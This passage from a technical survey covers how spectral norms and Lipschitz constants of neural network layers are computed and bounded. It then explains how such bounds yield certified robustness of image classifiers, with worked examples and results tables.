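In general, alternating between clipping and cutting converges to a kernel of the right size with norm at most c. Finding the closest such kernel requires a more elaborate procedure, Dykstra's algorithm. Sedghi and colleagues use neither during training. They do a single round every so many updates and rely on the weights changing slowly, so that each round continues from the last. They report that one round often brought the norm close to the target. The method therefore controls the norm approximately, even for a layer that really has circular padding. (A method from 2024 clips by gradient steps on the kernel weights themselves, so it has no cutting step.)

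### Clipping tests on CIFAR-10

Sedghi and colleagues trained a 32-layer residual network with 2.4 million weights on CIFAR-10 and clipped its convolutions every 100 updates. Without clipping, the test error was 6.2 percent.

| Clipping target c | Test error |
|---|---|
| No clipping | 6.2% |
| 1.0 | 5.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.3% |
| 0.1 | 6.7% |

Targets of 2.5 and 3.0 had little effect, since the unclipped norms were only between 2.5 and 2.8. With a target of 0.1, the error was higher than without clipping, but the network still classified more than 93 percent of the images correctly. This is possible partly because the network used batch normalization, whose scaling can restore much of the magnification that clipping removes. The lower test error is therefore not evidence that the whole network became less sensitive, and the experiment did not test the network against attacks.

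To separate the two effects, Sedghi and colleagues removed batch normalization and trained 150 networks with different clipping targets, learning rates, batch sizes and learning-rate schedules. Clipping improved the best result and made the outcome less sensitive to the other settings. It also helped in a similar experiment with batch normalization.

They also tested whether the exact spectrum was worth computing. In the same network, they clipped the singular values of the reshaped kernels every 100 updates, with targets from 0.05 to 1.0. The best accuracy, at a target of 0.2, was the same as with exact clipping. For a 3 × 3 kernel, a reshaped norm of 0.2 allows a true norm of up to 0.6, so the best settings of the two methods may have restricted the layers to a similar degree. When the aim is lower test error, trying several targets and keeping the best one can make up for a wrong norm,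 but a Lipschitz bound requires the true norm or a proven upper limit on it.

The exact method was also faster when clipping followed every update. On the same machine, 10,000 batches took 11,004 seconds with exact clipping and 14,490 seconds with reshaped kernels. The exact method does more arithmetic, but it splits the work into many small decompositions that a graphics processor can run in parallel.

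## The power method through automatic differentiation, 2018

Gouk and colleagues ran the power method with a transposed convolution, which the user must match to the layer's stride and padding. In 2018, Scaman and Virmaux replaced the transposed convolution with a gradient, which deep-learning software can compute for any linear layer. They also measured how far the product of the layers' norms can exceed a whole network's Lipschitz constant. The gap was very large, and later methods have closed it only for fairly small networks.

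### A gradient that applies M and its transpose

For a layer f(x) = Mx + b, Scaman and Virmaux define

g(x) = ½ ‖f(x) − f(0)‖².

Since f(0) = b, subtracting it removes the bias, so g(x) = ½‖Mx‖² and

∇g(x) = MᵀMx.

The derivative of ½‖y‖² with respect to y is y, so the backward pass starts at the layer's output with y = Mx and returns MᵀMx. One gradient call therefore does a full round of the power method:

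```
v ← a random vector
repeat N times:
    v ← ∇g(v)
    v ← v / ‖v‖
return ‖f(v) − f(0)‖
```

The user supplies only the function f, whatever its stride and padding.

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, use the same update. They note that it also works on a convolution and the batch normalization after it, treated as one linear map. During training they do one round per parameter update, as Yoshida and Miyato did. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) applies the idea to a bound for whole networks. It uses forward and backward passes through the layers instead of multiplying large matrices, which makes the bound usable with convolutions.

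### A run on the zero-padded example

The kernel (1, 2, 1) on a zero-padded signal of length 4 has singular values 3.618, 2.618, 1.382 and 0.382. Starting from (1, 0, 0, 0), the layer outputs (2, 1, 0, 0), and the backward pass turns this into (5, 4, 1, 0). The table continues the run without normalization, to keep the entries whole numbers.

| Rounds | Direction of v | Estimate of σ₁ |
|---|---|---|
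| 0 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 2.236 |
| 1 | (5, 4, 1, 0) | 3.196 |
| 2 | (42, 48, 27, 8) | 3.472 |
| 3 | (429, 572, 428, 196) | 3.574 |
| 4 | (4861, 7056, 6069, 3264) | 3.605 |
| Limit | (1, 1.618, 1.618, 1) | 3.618 |

Each round multiplies the ratio of v's component along v₂ to its component along v₁ by (σ₂/σ₁)², which is 0.524 here. The estimate converges faster than the direction of v because it depends on the squares of these components, so each round eventually multiplies its error by about 0.27.

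Convergence slows when the largest singular values are close together. On a zero-padded signal of length 32, the same kernel has σ₁ = 3.991 and σ₂ = 3.964, so the factor is 0.986 and the part along v₂ takes about 51 rounds to halve. This has little effect on the estimate, because the layer stretches any mixture of v₁ and v₂ by between 3.964 and 3.991. Slow convergence matters more for methods that need the direction v₁ itself. Luo and colleagues state the convergence rate assuming that one singular value is strictly the largest. If the two largest are equal, the estimate still converges to σ₁, but the vector converges to a mixture of the two directions that depends on the starting vector.

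Scaman and Virmaux remark that repeating the procedure gives the next singular values as well (a 2024 method extracts several at once).

### A stopped run underestimates the norm

For any unit vector v, ‖Mv‖ is at most σ₁. However long the power method runs, it therefore gives a lower bound on σ₁, which cannot guarantee an upper bound on the layer's Lipschitz constant.

Stopping the example after one round and dividing the kernel by 3.196 gives a layer whose true norm is 3.618/3.196, or about 1.13. Ten such layers without biases, with ReLUs between them, magnify the signal (1, 1.618, 1.618, 1) by a factor of about 3.5, although each layer has an estimated norm of 1. Stopping after two rounds still gives a factor of 1.5.

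The error is permanent if the starting signal has no component along v₁. The signal (1, 0, 0, −1) has none, because v₁ is the same when read backward and this signal changes sign. Later rounds don't introduce one, so the estimate settles at σ₂ = 2.618. A random start has a component along v₁ with probability 1, but that component may be very small.

Tsuzuku and colleagues prove a bound on the remaining error that depends on the last two estimates and the number of inputs. With one random start, it holds with a probability of only just over 20 percent, but the probability rises quickly with many parallel starts. For a convolution, they also prove an upper bound that always holds, which is the norm of the reshaped kernel times a constant. This bound refines the one used in Parseval networks, and later work tightened such bounds further.

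### The gradient of the spectral norm

Lowering σ₁ during training by gradient descent requires its derivative with respect to the weights. The norm σ₁ equals u₁ᵀMv₁, where v₁ is the unit input vector that M stretches most and u₁ is the unit vector in the direction of Mv₁. Changing the entry of M in row i and column j by a small amount t changes σ₁ by about t times the i-th entry of u₁ times the j-th entry of v₁. The gradient is therefore the matrix u₁v₁ᵀ, as in the penalty of Yoshida and Miyato. The vectors u₁ and v₁ also shift when M changes, but this has no first-order effect on σ₁ because they already maximize uᵀMv over unit vectors.

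Because a convolution has no stored M to adjust, the software holds the final v fixed and differentiates ‖f(v) − f(0)‖ with respect to the kernel weights. For the zero-padded (1, 2, 1) layer, this gives the gradient (0.809, 1, 0.809), so raising the middle weight by 0.01 raises the norm by 0.01, and raising either outer weight by the same amount raises it by about 0.008.

The gradient of the spectral norm does not exist when two or more singular values tie for the largest. Take the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 1 + t. For t near 0, its norm is the larger entry, which is 1 when t is negative and 1 + t when t is positive, so the norm has no derivative at t = 0. The software still returns u₁v₁ᵀ, using the singular vectors that the power method reached. If these vectors correspond to the first entry, a training step lowers that entry but leaves the norm at 1. Clipping several singular values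 to the same target creates such ties.

A circular single-channel convolution has pairs of equal singular values. The two values in a pair stay equal when the kernel changes, so σ₁ still has a gradient with respect to the kernel weights even though it may belong to such a pair, unless two different pairs tie.

### AutoLip

For whole networks, Scaman and Virmaux turn the rules for compositions and sums into an algorithm, AutoLip, that works on any function built from simple differentiable steps. AutoLip follows the software's record of elementary operations from input to output and gives each intermediate result a Lipschitz bound, starting with 1 for the input. For each later operation, it multiplies each input's bound by the operation's largest slope with respect to that input, then adds the products.

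One of their examples is

f(x) = ln(1 + e^(x/2)) + |x/2 − ω sin x|, with ω ≥ 0.

The term x/2 has Lipschitz bound 1/2. The function ln(1 + e^z) has slope at most 1, so the first summand also has bound 1/2. Inside the absolute value, the bounds add up to 1/2 + ω, and taking the absolute value doesn't change this bound. Adding the first summand's bound gives 1 + ω, which here is the exact Lipschitz constant.

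AutoLip gives the product bound for a chain of linear layers and 1-Lipschitz activation functions, and 1 + L for a residual block. It requires every slope to be bounded. Multiplying by a fixed weight meets this condition, but multiplying two quantities that both depend on the input does not, because the slope with respect to one is the value of the other.

### Why the exact constant is hard to compute

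A network with two linear layers already shows the difficulty. Take

f(x) = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(−0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂).

The first matrix of f, M₁, has the rows (1, 0) and (−0.6, 0.8), and its second matrix is the row (1, 1). At any input, each ReLU either passes its value on or blocks it, so the gradient of f is the sum of the rows of M₁ whose ReLUs pass. If only one ReLU passes, the gradient has length 1. If both pass, it is (0.4, 0.8), with length 0.894. The Lipschitz constant is the largest gradient length, 1. The product bound is √2 × 1.265, or 1.79.

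With n ReLUs, there are up to 2ⁿ patterns to check. The proof that a fast alternative is unlikely to exist uses networks of this form. Let s be a vector with a 1 for each ReLU that passes its input and a 0 for each that doesn't. The squared length of the gradient is then sᵀHs, where H = M₁M₁ᵀ. Maximizing this expression over all s with entries between 0 and 1 is NP-hard, and the maximum occurs at a corner, where every entry is 0 or 1. If H has full rank, each pattern occurs for some input. A fast method for computing the Lipschitz constant would therefore also solve this NP-hard problem quickly.

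Later results rule out most ways around this. Jordan and Dimakis, in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020), proved that even approximating the constant is hard when distance is measured as the sum of the changes in the entries or as the largest change. Their own solver, LipMIP, finds these constants exactly by integer programming, but takes so much computation that it only works on small networks. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) extends the hardness result to Euclidean distance. For three-layer networks, approximating the constant within any factor is NP-hard, because any such approximation would show whether the constant is zero. Deciding that is equivalent to deciding whether a two-layer network ever has a positive output, which is already NP-hard.

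*Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* (Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana, 2026) proves that computing the Euclidean constant remains hard even with few inputs and for plain sums of ReLUs like the one in the example. Under a standard assumption, the exponent in the running time has to grow with the number of inputs. The constant for the sum of absolute changes, however, takes only polynomial time to compute for input-convex ReLU networks, according to *Parameterized Complexity of $L_p$-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks* (2026).

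### SeqLip and misaligned layers

The product bound is too high in the example because the two layers are badly aligned. M₁ sends the input direction it stretches most to (1, −1)/√2, which is perpendicular to (1, 1)/√2, the direction the second layer stretches most. The ReLUs can improve the alignment by zeroing one entry, but only up to an overlap of 1/2.

SeqLip, the second algorithm of Scaman and Virmaux, accounts for this. It writes the network's derivative as a product of the layer matrices, with a diagonal matrix of slopes between 0 and 1 for each set of activations, and maximizes the norm over these slopes. Doing this for all activations at once takes too much computation, so SeqLip splits the product at each inner layer. The square roots of that layer's singular values go into both the problem for the activations before it and the problem for those after it. A network with K linear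 layers has K − 1 separate problems, and the bound is the product of their maximum norms. The two-layer example has only one problem, and SeqLip gives the exact value of 1.

To estimate the possible gain, suppose that each layer's largest singular value is far above the rest, so that only the overlap between u, the main output direction of one layer, and v, the main input direction of the next, matters. The activations can weight each product uᵢvᵢ by anything from 0 to 1, and the overlap is largest when they keep the products of one sign and drop the others. If u and v are independent random directions with many entries, the absolute values of the products sum to about 2/π. Half of this comes from the positive products, so the largest overlap is about 1/π. Each set of activations then lowers the bound by a factor of about π. Five linear layers have four sets of activations between them, which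 lower the bound by a factor of about π⁴, or 97.

Real layers have other large singular values, which limits the gain. An orthogonal layer stretches every direction equally, and for a chain of such layers of equal width, SeqLip gives the same value as the product bound.

For layers of up to about 20 neurons (single entries of a layer's output), Scaman and Virmaux check all patterns of zeros and ones. For larger layers they search by gradient ascent, which they call Greedy SeqLip. It came within 1 percent of the exact optimum wherever they could compute both. But like a power method stopped early, it gives a value that is too low if it misses the maximum. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019) point out in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* that the greedy version may underestimate the Lipschitz constant.

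### How loose the product bound is

Scaman and Virmaux compared these bounds with lower bounds, which they obtained by searching for inputs with large derivatives.

| Network | Product bound | Greedy SeqLip | Best lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 2 inputs, 4 layers | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.56 |
| Dense, 2 inputs, 10 layers | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |
| Convolutional, MNIST, 4 layers | 174 | 86 | 25.5 |
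| Convolutional, MNIST, 10 layers | 4.5 million | 820,000 | 107.8 |
| AlexNet | 36.2 million | 5.45 million | none given |

With two inputs, a fine grid covers the whole input space, so the lower bounds for the dense networks are close to the true constants. The product bound is therefore about 1,100 times too high for ten layers and 5 times too high for four.

For the ten-layer MNIST network, the product bound is about 42,000 times the lower bound, but part of this gap may come from a weak lower bound. Networks with many inputs required simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse point to escape a local maximum. On the ten-layer dense network, this search found only 5.77, a third of the value found on the grid. Even if the true constant of the MNIST network were ten times the value found, the product bound would still be about 4,000 times too high.

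The AlexNet figures are less certain because the SeqLip value uses only the 200 largest singular values of each layer, so it is an approximation, not a proven bound. Scaman and Virmaux leave open whether the true constant is close to this value or far below it.

Tsuzuku and colleagues found a much smaller gap on a conventionally trained convolutional network. Its bound was about 40 times the largest gradient they could find anywhere. That gradient was only 1.13 times the largest one near a typical data point, so most of the looseness came from how the bound combines the layers.

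### Semidefinite bounds

Since then, the most accurate general bounds have come from semidefinite programming, a form of optimization with the constraint that a certain matrix, which depends on the unknowns, has no negative eigenvalues. Fazlyab and colleagues introduced it for this purpose in a method called LipSDP. Like SeqLip, it uses the fact that activation functions have slopes between 0 and 1, but it considers all layers together.

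Suppose that the input of the two-layer example changes by d. Let a₁ and a₂ be the resulting changes at the inputs of the two ReLUs, and b₁ and b₂ the changes at their outputs. Each bᵢ lies between 0 and aᵢ, so bᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ) is never negative. Now choose a weight λ ≥ 0 and look for a number ρ such that

(b₁ + b₂)² + 2λ [b₁(a₁ − b₁) + b₂(a₂ − b₂)] ≤ ρ ‖d‖²

for every d and for all numbers b₁ and b₂ whatsoever. In the real network the bracket is at least zero, so the squared output change (b₁ + b₂)² is at most ρ‖d‖², and √ρ is a Lipschitz bound. The inequality is a condition on the eigenvalues of a matrix that depends linearly on ρ and λ, so a solver can find the smallest possible ρ. Here it is 16/15, with λ = 4/3. The resulting bound is 1.033, compared with the true constant of 1 and the product bound of 1.79.

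LipSDP can use one weight per layer, which is faster, or one per neuron, which is more accurate. Fazlyab and colleagues proposed a third variant that links pairs of neurons and should be even more accurate. Other researchers have since reported counterexamples to this variant, so *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) uses one weight per neuron instead. On MNIST networks with five hidden layers, LipSDP's bounds with one weight per neuron were tighter than SeqLip's and close to the true constants.

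This accuracy takes a lot of computation. With one weight per neuron, bounding a network with a single hidden layer of 500 neurons took 5 seconds, but bounding one with 3,000 neurons took more than 12 minutes. Fazlyab and colleagues also bounded a network of 500 layers with 100 neurons each in about 12 minutes, by splitting it into pieces of five layers and multiplying their bounds. Multiplying the bounds brings back some of the looseness of the product bound.

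Later work has mostly reduced the computation needed for deep networks. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) splits LipSDP's large matrix condition into an equivalent set of smaller ones. Another method, ECLipsE, processes the layers in order, passing each one a matrix that summarizes the earlier layers, so its running time grows only linearly with depth. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) describes ECLipsE's bounds as nearly as tight as LipSDP's. A faster version, ECLipsE-Fast, replaces the optimization with explicit formulas but usually gives looser bounds.

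*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) extends ECLipsE to bounds that hold only within a given distance of one input. Within a small region, many activation functions have a narrower range of slopes than 0 to 1, which tightens the bound. For a random network with 30 layers of 128 neurons, the product bound was about 3 × 10¹⁰, while the norm of the derivative at the center of the region was 0.0015. The new bounds approached 0.0015 once the radius fell to about 1/125. Random networks can be unusually flat, so this is an extreme case. On a small MNIST network trained to have small derivatives, the distance over which the local bounds guaranteed an unchanged answer was on average 6.14 times that guaranteed by the product bound.

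The older methods were too slow for some networks in their comparison. SeqLip gave no result within ten minutes for 5 layers of 40 neurons. On the larger networks, with 30 to 70 layers of 60 to 120 neurons, LipSDP took more than an hour unless they split the networks into pieces. Their own method handled the largest size, about 8,400 neurons in total, but they leave convolutional and residual networks to future work.

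Width remains the main obstacle for convolutions. *Scalable Lipschitz Estimation for CNNs* (2024) found no existing speed-up that worked for networks both deep and wide. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) still rated methods based on LipSDP as far less scalable than the product of norms. The 2026 review by Luo and colleagues describes these methods as much stronger but says they need considerably more computation. LipSDP can treat a convolution only by unrolling it into a dense layer. With 64 output channels and a 32 × 32 image, that layer has 65,536 neurons, nearly eight times as many as the largest network in Xu and Sivaranjani's comparison. For convolutional networks of ordinary size, the practical bound is therefore still the product of the layers' norms, which training can lower by keeping each norm small.

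## Guarantees from Lipschitz bounds and their cost in accuracy, 2018 to 2024

A classifier computes a score for each class and outputs the class with the highest score. To change the output, an attacker has to move the scores enough that another class scores highest, and a Lipschitz bound limits how far the scores can move for a given change to the input. In 2018, Tsuzuku and colleagues used these two facts to compute a certificate with only one run of the network per image. The certified distances were negligible for conventionally trained networks, so researchers began to train networks for larger certificates and to build layers with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Such networks classify unaltered images less accurately than ordinary ones, and researchers disagree about why.

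### The certificate

Suppose that class y has the top score for an input and leads the runner-up by m. Changing the input by δ changes the scores by some vector Δ, so y's lead over another class j changes by Δ_y − Δ_j. Since (a − b)² is never more than 2(a² + b²),

|Δ_y − Δ_j| ≤ √2 · √(Δ_y² + Δ_j²) ≤ √2 ‖Δ‖ ≤ √2 L ‖δ‖,

where L is a Lipschitz bound for the whole network. Class y therefore keeps its lead over every other class as long as

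‖δ‖ < m / (√2 · L).

The factor √2 covers the worst case, in which the top score falls and a rival score rises by the same amount. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) gives a general version, in which the factor is 2 if distance means the largest change in any single entry.

With a lead of m = 1 and a Lipschitz bound of L = 1, the certified radius is 0.707. Scaman and Virmaux computed a product bound of 4.5 million for their ten-layer MNIST network. With the same lead, that bound gives a radius of about 0.00000016. The smallest change to one pixel of an ordinary digital image is 1/255, about 25,000 times larger, so the certificate doesn't rule out any attack.

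Multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't change the certified radius, because it multiplies the lead and L by the same factor. A large lead alone therefore doesn't show that a network is robust. Brau and colleagues give an example with a CIFAR-10 image, for which the lead of a ResNet-56, a residual network of 56 layers, fell from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07. Because a lead can shrink by at most √2 L per unit of distance, the network's Lipschitz constant must be at least 103. A 1-Lipschitz network had a certified radius of about 0.24 for the same image.

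Treating the last layer separately gives a tighter certificate. If that layer is dense with rows w₁, w₂ and so on, and L′ bounds the Lipschitz constant of the network before it, then the lead of class y over class j changes by at most L′ ‖w_y − w_j‖ ‖δ‖. For the rows (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), ‖w_y − w_j‖ is 0.632, whereas √2 times the layer's spectral norm is 1.897. The certified radius is three times as large because the two scores mostly rise and fall together.

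A certificate guarantees only that the predicted class stays the same, whether it is right or wrong. Certified accuracy at radius ε is therefore the fraction of test inputs for which the correct class's score exceeds every other score by more than √2 L ε.

### Training for a larger radius

Tsuzuku and colleagues put the certificate into the training objective. Their method, Lipschitz-margin training, adds √2 c L to every score except that of the correct class, where L is the bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, and then computes the usual loss. The loss is low only if the correct class still has the highest score after this addition, in which case the certified radius is at least c. The gradient also passes through L, so a training step can lower the loss either by increasing the correct class's margin over the others or by reducing the layers' norms. Estimating the norms takes about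 as much computation as adding one image to the batch. If c is very large, the best network is a constant function, which has L = 0.

On a small convolutional network, the method raised the median certified radius from 0.012 to 1.02. It also tightened the bound. After conventional training, the bound was about 40 times the largest gradient that Tsuzuku and colleagues could find, and the method reduced this ratio to 1.42. The smallest successful attack they found was typically 1.72 times the certified radius, and most of that gap still came from the looseness of the bound.

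They then trained 16-layer wide residual networks on the photographs of house numbers that Cisse and colleagues had used, and attacked the networks with 100 iterations of an optimizer.

| Accuracy | Weight decay | Parseval network | Spectral norm penalty | Lipschitz-margin training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.31% | 98.30% | 98.27% | 96.38% |
| Under attack, size 0.2 | 72.38% | 71.35% | 73.66% | 86.90% |
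| Under attack, size 0.5 | 20.98% | 17.92% | 20.35% | 55.11% |
| Under attack, size 1.0 | 2.02% | 0.94% | 1.39% | 17.69% |

The two older methods gave almost no protection here. Tsuzuku and colleagues attribute this partly to batch normalization, which cancels the limits on the convolutions unless the method includes it in the bound, as theirs does. Their method lowered clean accuracy by two points, but its guarantee was weak, with a median certified radius of 0.029. A modified network with a stronger setting reached a median radius above 0.08, but clean accuracy dropped to 86 percent.

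Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, gave the network an extra class that means "cannot certify". If j is the top class and Kᵢ bounds the Lipschitz constant of score yᵢ, the score of the extra class is

y_⊥ = max over i ≠ j of yᵢ + (Kᵢ + K_j) ε.

GloRo Nets add an extra class, "cannot certify", to the network's output. Its score is the highest that any rival class could reach within radius ε, plus the most that the leading class's score could fall. Suppose the class scores are 3, 2.2 and 0, and the Lipschitz bound Kᵢ on each score is 1. At ε = 0.3 the extra class scores 2.8, which is below 3, so the prediction is certified. At ε = 0.5 it scores 3.2, so the prediction is not certified. Training uses an ordinary loss in which "cannot certify" is never the right answer. GloRo Nets can also be trained with a second loss that weighs accuracy and robustness separately.

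Leino and colleagues tested them on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255, or about 0.141, which has become the usual radius for this dataset. Within this small radius, an attacker can shift one color value of one pixel by 36 of its 255 steps, or shift 1,296 of the image's 3,072 values by one step each.

| Network on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Attack accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.7% | 31.9% | 0.0% |
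| GloRo | 77.0% | 69.2% | 58.4% |
| Randomized smoothing | 74.1% | not given | 64.2% |

The share of images that the network classifies correctly under every change within the radius lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under attack, here between 58.4 and 69.2 percent. Randomized smoothing, the main alternative, classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. Its certified accuracy was higher, but its guarantee holds only with high probability, and certifying the test set took more than ten hours, compared with 0.4 seconds for GloRo. The loss in clean accuracy depends on the dataset. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the GloRo network lost only 0.4 points compared with an ordinary network, though the ordinary network's accuracy was just 35.9 percent.

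Leino and colleagues let the power method underestimate the norms during training but run it to convergence afterward, because an underestimate would make the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues found exploitable flaws in GloRo's published code while building a formally verified certifier. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42 percent of the MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although attacks within that radius succeeded.

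### Layers with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1

A second approach fixes the Lipschitz constant L in advance. If every layer is 1-Lipschitz, so is the network, and training only has to increase the margin between the correct class's score and the next highest. Dividing each layer's weights by their spectral norm would make every layer 1-Lipschitz, but most input directions would then shrink at every layer, along with the gradients that training needs. Orthogonal layers prevent this shrinkage because they preserve length in every direction. They also make the product of the layers' spectral norms a more accurate bound on L, since it no longer matters whether the directions one layer stretches most line up with those the next layer stretches most.

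Trockman and Kolter (2021), in *Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform*, construct orthogonal matrices from unrestricted weights. From any square matrix B they form A = B − Bᵀ, which satisfies Aᵀ = −A (such a matrix is skew-symmetric), and compute

Q = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

The inverse always exists because the eigenvalues of A are imaginary, so I + A has no eigenvalue of zero. Multiplying out QᵀQ gives the identity. In two dimensions, A has a single free number a, and Q is a rotation by 2 arctan(a). No finite a gives a half turn, and in general the method can't produce a matrix with an eigenvalue of −1.

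For a circular convolution, Trockman and Kolter apply the same formula to the small matrix for each frequency, with the complex conjugate transpose in place of the transpose. For example, on a signal of length 4, the kernel that copies each value from its right neighbor has the Fourier transform 1, i, −1, −i. Subtracting the conjugates leaves 0, 2i, 0, −2i, and the formula turns these into 1, (−3 − 4i)/5, 1, (−3 + 4i)/5, all of magnitude 1. Transforming back gives the kernel (0.2, −0.4, 0.8, 0.4). One nonzero weight has spread over the whole signal, as happened with clipping in the work of Sedghi and colleagues. Trockman and Kolter keep these large kernels and apply them in the frequency domain. The construction requires circular padding and a stride of 1, so they emulate larger strides by rearranging pixels into extra channels.

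Singla and Feizi's skew orthogonal convolution, also from 2021, uses the exponential series instead:

exp(A)x = x + Ax + A²x/2! + A³x/3! + …

If A is skew-symmetric, exp(A) is orthogonal. In two dimensions, exp(A) is a rotation by the angle a, so half turns are possible. Computing each successive power of A takes one more application of an ordinary convolution with a small kernel. According to *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (Prach, Brau and colleagues, 2024), the method keeps 5 terms of the power series for exp(A) during training and 12 afterward, and scales A to a norm of at most 1. At that norm, the omitted terms total at most about 1 percent of the input's length during training and a few billionths afterward.

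The other two constructions don't enforce exact orthogonality. Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, rescale the columns of an arbitrary matrix P. Let rᵢ be the sum of the absolute values in row i of PᵀP, and let D be the diagonal matrix with entries 1/√rᵢ. Then PD has a spectral norm of at most 1. To see why, write x = Dz and use the fact that |xᵢxⱼ| is at most (xᵢ² + xⱼ²)/2:

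‖PDz‖² = xᵀPᵀPx ≤ Σᵢ rᵢxᵢ² = ‖z‖².

This almost-orthogonal layer, or AOL, gives a proven upper limit without any iteration. For a single-channel convolution, the row sum comes from multiplying the kernel by shifted copies of itself. The kernel (1, 2, 1) gives 1 + 4 + 6 + 4 + 1 = 16, so AOL divides the kernel by 4, which is exactly its circular norm. The kernel (1, 1, −2) gives 12, and dividing by √12 leaves a norm of about 0.92 on long signals, so the method is sometimes stricter than necessary. If the columns of P are already perpendicular, PD has perpendicular columns of length 1 and therefore a norm of exactly 1, which fits the finding that training drives the layers close to orthogonality.

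Araujo, Havens and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks*, place most earlier constructions in one framework and derive a new residual layer from it, called SLL. In its simplest form it computes

x − 2W T⁻¹ ReLU(Wᵀx + b),

where T is the diagonal matrix of the row sums of |WᵀW|, as in AOL. The rule for sums would give a single-number layer with W = 1 and b = 0 a bound of 1 + 2 = 3. The layer actually computes x − 2 ReLU(x), which equals −|x| and has Lipschitz constant 1. An earlier version, the convex potential layer or CPL, divides by the squared spectral norm of W instead of using T. Because both layers contain the activation function, they are not linear.

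Computational requirements differ widely. In the table, c is the number of channels, s the width of the image and k the width of the kernel. The last column, taken from the technical appendix of *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (2024), shows how many passes through CIFAR-10 a network of about 25 million weights completed in two hours.

| Layer | Preparing the weights | Extra work per input | Passes in two hours |
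|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | about s²c³ steps | Fourier transforms | 70 |
| Skew exponential | small | several convolutions instead of one | 201 |
| AOL | about c³k⁴ steps | none | 367 |
| SLL | about c³k⁴ steps | a second convolution | 353 |

With 64 channels, 3 × 3 kernels and a 32 × 32 image, s²c³ is about 270 million and c³k⁴ is about 21 million. After training, the software can store the prepared weights, so an AOL layer runs as fast as an ordinary convolution, but the skew exponential still needs its extra convolutions. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) regard the overhead of producing orthogonal or nearly orthogonal matrices as a major reason certified networks stayed small.

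Prach and colleagues also checked whether such layers are 1-Lipschitz. A 1-Lipschitz layer can't increase the variance of a batch, meaning the average squared distance of its images from their mean. The variance rose from layer to layer in the published code for ECO, another orthogonal layer. Using the power method, they confirmed that individual layers had norms above 1, at least in their architecture. They left ECO out of the comparison.

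### Functions that norm-limited ReLU networks cannot represent

Even a perfect bound might reduce accuracy if 1-Lipschitz networks can represent too few functions. Huster, Chiang and Chadha raised this objection in *Limitations of the Lipschitz Constant as a Defense Against Adversarial Examples* (2018). They found simple functions, including the absolute value, that a ReLU network can't represent if the product of its layers' norms has to equal the function's true Lipschitz constant.

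For example, a network with one hidden layer cannot represent |x| under these bounds. Let f(x) = w₁ReLU(a₁x) + w₂ReLU(a₂x) + …, where the vectors a and w each have length at most 1. To the right of zero, only the neurons with positive aᵢ are active, and the slope is the sum of their products wᵢaᵢ. This sum can reach 1 only if both vectors have length 1 and are zero for all other neurons. The slope to the left of zero is then 0 instead of −1. The best that such a network can do is |x|/2.

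Anil, Lucas and Grosse responded in *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (2019) by changing the activation function. Their activation, GroupSort, divides the neurons into groups and sorts the values within each group. With groups of two, it outputs the larger and the smaller value of each pair, and this case is called MaxMin. Sorting only reorders the values, so it does not reduce the gradient's norm. For example, MaxMin can compute the absolute value between two linear layers of norm 1. The first layer sends x to (x, −x)/√2, MaxMin sorts this into (|x|, −|x|)/√2, and the last layer, with weights (1, −1)/√2, returns |x|.

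They also proved that norm-limited GroupSort networks can approximate every Lipschitz function with a single output as closely as desired on a closed and bounded set of inputs. The proof relies on the fact that these networks can form the maximum and the minimum of any two functions they can represent. It measures distance by the largest change in any entry when it limits the layers' norms, and Brau and colleagues caution that the result doesn't carry over directly to Euclidean distance. The result also doesn't limit how many neurons an approximation needs or show that training would find one.

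ReLU alone was not the obstacle. According to Brau and colleagues, Murari and colleagues proved in 2025 that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU can also approximate every 1-Lipschitz function, and the layer above that computes −|x| suggests why. This result, too, covers only functions with one output, while a classifier with ten classes has ten. In practice, sorting helps. Leino and colleagues found that GloRo networks did substantially better with MaxMin than with ReLU, and Prach and colleagues use MaxMin in all their networks.

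### Separated classes and limited data

*A Closer Look at Accuracy Versus Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) concluded that common image datasets allow a classifier, in principle, to be both accurate and robust. If two images of different classes are less than 2ε apart, no classifier can be right and robust at radius ε on both. The paper measured the distances between images of different classes in these datasets and found that they are well above twice the usual attack sizes.

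For two classes A and B that are at least 2r apart, such a function is easy to write down:

f(x) = ½ (distance from x to B − distance from x to A).

Moving x by some amount changes each distance by at most that amount, so f is 1-Lipschitz. It is at least r on every point of A and at most −r on every point of B, so its sign is correct on both classes with a certified radius of r. The radius needs no factor of √2 because f is a single score. Leino and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that if a network's local Lipschitz constants certify a finite set of points, some other function certifies the same points with one global constant, so in principle global bounds can certify as much as local ones.

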